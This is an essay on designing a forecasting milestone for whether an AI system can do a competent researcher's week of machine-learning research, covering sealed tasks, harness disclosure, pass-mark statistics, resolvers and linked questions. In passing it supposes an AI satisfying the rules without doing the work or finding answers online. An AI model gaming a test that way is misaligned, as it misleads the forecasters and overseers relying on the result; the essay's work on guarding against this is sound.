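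To make the milestone checkable, its author should first write down in one sentence what they want to know. Here it might be "Can an AI, left alone, produce what a competent researcher produces in a week?" The author then fixes every condition that could change the answer, and looks for ways an AI could satisfy the rules without doing what the sentence describes. Other people should look too before the question opens, because once people have made forecasts, any repair is unfair to some of them. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, the betting site Polymarket has offered hundreds of dollars for finding a flaw in its rules.

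For the research milestone, the question could be: "Will an AI system pass a sealed test of week-long machine-learning research that starts before January 1, 2030?" It needs nine rules:

| Clause | Rule | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Any model, released or internal, with software and settings that its developer fixes beforehand | The developer adjusts the software after seeing the tasks |
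| Tools and budget | Seven days, web access, $12,000 of model use and a set allowance of processors per task, with no human help | A company spends $1 million on each task |
| Tasks | 40 questions from unpublished projects, chosen at random from a larger pool and kept sealed | The AI finds the answers online |
| Human comparison | Three researchers each spend 40 hours on every task, without AI agents | A "week" of work grows as researchers get better AI |
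| Pass mark | At least 27 successes, with one attempt per task | One person is satisfied with 10 successes, another wants 39 |
| Resolver | METR runs the test, and a panel of three settles disputes | The developer grades its own AI |
| Public evidence | All tasks, reports, grades and failed entries | The developer enters ten systems and announces only the one that passed |
| Deadline | The test starts by December 31, 2029 (UTC), and METR reports by June 30, 2030 | The AI finishes in December, the grades arrive in February, and nobody knows which date counts |
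| Fallbacks | METR tests the best systems it can get every year, and the question is void if it never does | Nobody runs the test, and the question resolves to no although AI can do the work |

METR is only an example, and it would have to agree.

### The model, its settings and its software

*Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a test score as the joint result of the model, its settings, the software around it and the scoring. The settings include how long the model may reason before it answers. The software, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model its tools and controls what it sees and when it stops.

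Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a software test on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. With the standard harness, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with one harness and 6 with another. Some of that gap may be luck, since another model went from 11 successes to 13 when the test was simply repeated.

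The choice of harness doesn't always have a large effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three harnesses on 642 software tasks, and the success rate barely changed for two of the three models. But one of those two, Kimi K3, used twice as much text per solved task under one harness as under another. With a fixed budget, the choice of harness could therefore affect whether it finished a task.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well rankings from such tests would hold up under new conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of complete systems (a model plus its harness) scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84, and even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised those scores by at most 0.10.

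The milestone should therefore apply to a complete system. Zhang and colleagues recommend that testers comparing models use the same harness for all of them or vary it systematically, which is good advice for finding out whether the model or the harness produced a result. But a milestone only needs to establish that some system can do the work, so the developer may choose the harness, as long as it discloses the choice.

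Allowing internal models also matters. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. If a question counted only released models, its resolution date might show when Anthropic removed that limit rather than when a model first had the capability.

### What "on its own" allows

The budget of $12,000 per task is based on AI use at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026, or $12,000 in a five-day week. It is generous compared with the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent, but their agents managed that money badly. Two left more than half unspent, and a third, running GPT-5.6 Sol, used it all in just over two days.

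Agents also tend to stop too soon. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave agents open scientific problems and relaunched any agent that quit without a complete submission. An agent can be relaunched automatically and still count as working alone if the developer builds in the relaunch beforehand. A person who reads the draft and sends the agent back to work is doing part of a supervisor's job. Under the rules above, people may repair the test equipment but may not comment on the research.

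### Forty sealed tasks

The result could depend on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A test made up of 40 week-long monitoring jobs could therefore be easy to pass. For this milestone, each task should be a question that the AI has to answer by choosing its own experiments.

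Using unpublished projects keeps the answers off the web, but if the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can still access the tasks during the test. METR would therefore need a new set of tasks each year.

Human researchers do the same 40 tasks, and their reports set the standard for a week of work. For each task, three experts rank the AI's report alongside three human reports without being told who wrote which. The AI succeeds at a task if at least two of the experts rank its report no lower than the middle human report.

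Graders also need to know what to reward. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a blind comparison of studies by 936 AI agents with recent human papers. The agents' work scored higher on rigour and clarity, and lower on novelty and significance. Only 20% of it introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. An AI could therefore pass or fail depending on which quality the graders reward. One fair instruction is to ask graders which report they would rather have when deciding what the project should do next.

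### Why the pass mark is 27

A fourth researcher as good as the other three would match or beat the middle report about half the time. A 50% success rate therefore means the AI is about as good as a typical researcher, and a natural requirement would be more than 50%, or at least 21 successes.

That rule is fragile. Suppose the AI succeeds at 24 tasks, or 60%. Forty tasks are only a sample of the research it might do, so its true success rate could be higher or lower. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval for small tests:

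$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 24 successes out of 40, the interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the result is compatible with an AI that is slightly worse than a typical researcher. The usual textbook formula gives 45% to 75%, but it is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If the AI succeeded at all 40 tasks, that formula would give an interval containing only 100%, while the Wilson interval would start at 91%.

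The whole interval lies above 50% only from 27 successes. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule:

| True success rate | At least 21 of 40 | At least 27 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 2% |
| 60% | 87% | 21% |
| 70% | 99% | 70% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 98% |

The difference grows when several systems take the test. If five systems each have a true rate of 50% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 94% with a pass mark of 21 and 9% with a pass mark of 27.

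The drawback of the stricter rule is that an AI with a true success rate of 60% would usually fail. In practice, the rule identifies when AI becomes clearly better than a typical researcher, which may be months after it matches one. Using more tasks would shorten that delay. With 160 tasks, the same standard of evidence would require 93 successes, or 58%.

Allowing only one attempt matters for a similar reason. An AI with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would complete about 66% of the tasks if it were allowed three attempts at each.

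### Who decides, and when nobody can

A company has an interest in the result, and its own staff may be poor judges of it. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about the use of the company's model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

People who bet on a question shouldn't be able to influence its outcome either. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a Polymarket question about how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more. Sensible rules would bar both the graders and METR's staff from betting.

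Even an honest resolver may be unable to count an event that happened if the named source doesn't confirm it. Another market, on whether North Korea would launch a missile, required the US Department of Defense to confirm the launch. North Korea launched one, but the department wouldn't comment on the details, so the question resolved to no. Traders can insist on the named source even when nobody doubts the facts. *All Precedents*, a guide to disputes on Polymarket, describes voters who waited for the Federal Register to list a president's executive orders, although the White House had already published them.

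Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks question writers whether they want to forecast what a source will publish or what is true. If they don't specify, Metaculus assumes they want to forecast what is true and tries to replace a source that stops working. The research milestone is about what is true, so if METR closed, the panel could appoint another tester to apply the same rules.

Metaculus has two ways to end a question without scoring anyone. It calls a question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. If METR's records were destroyed before it could grade the reports, the research question would be ambiguous. If nobody ever ran the test, it would be annulled, because the question was based on the assumption that somebody would.

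Annulment can itself bias forecasts. Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are "yes" and "annulled". If developers entered only systems they expected to pass, forecasters would do best to answer almost 100%, whatever they thought of AI. METR therefore has to test the best systems it can get every year, so that a failed test can resolve the question to no. A second question could ask whether METR will run the test at all, much as the betting site Augur has let traders buy contracts that pay out if a question proves invalid.

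No list of rules covers every case, so whoever writes a milestone has to decide how much to leave to judgement. *Systematizing epistemics* contrasts writing the details in advance with stating principles and a procedure for working out the details later. Detailed rules can produce an absurd result, as with the missile. If the arbiter has wide discretion, people forecast the arbiter's opinion instead of the event. Metaculus appoints a "Resolution Council" of named people for its most important questions. For this milestone, the panel would rule only on cases that the rules don't cover, guided by the original sentence about what a competent researcher produces in a week.

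### A ladder of thresholds

A single threshold can stop being informative long before its deadline if AI improves as unexpectedly fast as it did on FrontierMath. Parallel Forecast advises setting thresholds where the outcome is most uncertain, but nobody in 2026 knows where that will be in 2028.

A ladder solves this by asking the same question at several thresholds. Metaculus can put such questions on one page as a group. A forecaster might give these chances that an AI passes before 2030:

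| Length of each task | Chance |
|---|---|
| One day | 85% |
| One week | 60% |
| One month | 30% |
| Three months | 12% |

If an AI passes the one-week test in 2027, the longer ones are still open. The one-day test will show if progress stalls. The ladder also shows how fast a forecaster expects AI to improve, and makes it easy to spot contradictions, such as giving the three-month test a higher chance than the one-month test.

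Month-long tasks, at the top of the ladder, would take four times as much human work as week-long ones, so METR might be able to include only ten. An AI system would then have to succeed on at least nine of them for the whole interval to lie above 50%.

### A question about reaction and a question about impact

Even a clear pass would not reveal whether anyone had acted on it or whether the economy had changed. Those need separate questions. For the reaction, one could ask:

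> Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2030, will California enact a law that requires an AI developer to publish, at least once a year, a measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI?

Anyone could settle this by checking the state's published laws. OpenAI already thinks AI companies should have to report how far AI is speeding up its own development, so California might pass such a law well before any system passes the test, or it might not act even after one does.

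For the impact, one could ask:

> Will US real GDP per person in 2033 be at least 25% above its highest annual level up to and including 2030, according to the first full-year figure that the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes?

Without a recession, that would take growth of about 7.7% a year for three years. As in the growth bet, comparing output with its earlier peak keeps an ordinary recovery from counting, but several years of 10% growth would also satisfy this question.

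Merging all three into "Will AI automate research, force governments to act and transform the economy by 2033?" would make the answer no if any one part failed. Suppose an AI passed the test in 2028, California acted in 2029, and growth stayed at 2%. The answer would be no, the same as if AI had made no progress, and we wouldn't know it until 2034.

### Linking the questions

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Let *C* be a pass on the capability test and *I* a yes on the impact question. Suppose a forecaster gives a pass a 60% chance, and gives the impact a 20% chance if an AI passes and 2% if none does. The overall chance of the impact is then:

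$$P(I) = 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.128$$

That is 12.8%. If an AI passes, the forecaster should raise this to 20%, and if none does, lower it to 2%.

Two people can both put the chance of impact at 12.8% for opposite reasons. One might think a pass is 90% likely but expect slow diffusion, and so put the chance of impact after a pass at only 14%. The other might think a pass is 30% likely and put the chance of impact after it at 38%. If both put the chance of impact without a pass at 2%, each arrives at 12.8% overall. A question about impact alone would hide their disagreement, but a pass in 2028 would move the first person's estimate to 14% and the second's to 38%.

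Metaculus offers conditional pairs for this purpose. It scores the forecast whose condition came true and annuls the other. If nobody ran the capability test, neither condition would be met, so the fallback rule also affects the linked forecasts.

The forecasts are also conditioned on whether an AI passes this particular test. An AI with a true success rate of 60% would usually fail it, so some worlds without a pass have very capable AI, and the forecaster should allow for them in the 2%. The gap between 20% and 2% does not measure how much growth the AI would cause, because heavy investment could make both a pass and fast growth more likely.

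### What better wording can't fix

A company may never enter a system that could pass the test. Outsiders can't force it to, and they may not know the system exists. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's partly redacted study of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Counting recent unreleased models raised the estimated speedup in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, so anyone who looked only at released models would have underestimated it.

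The test would also be expensive. Three people working 40 hours on each of 40 tasks adds up to 4,800 hours, or $480,000 at $100 an hour. Each AI system could use another $480,000 of model time, and processors and graders would cost extra. METR would have to repeat the test with new tasks every year. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers, partly because good grading takes experts days.

People may also accept the result and still disagree about what it means. Kirgis and colleagues grant that AI might greatly speed up AI research without doing open-ended projects, for instance by improving models against fixed measures. Someone who believes that would not be much reassured if an AI failed the test. They should write a second capability question about how much an AI can improve a model in a week when it has a score to aim at, and forecast the same impact question conditional on the answer.
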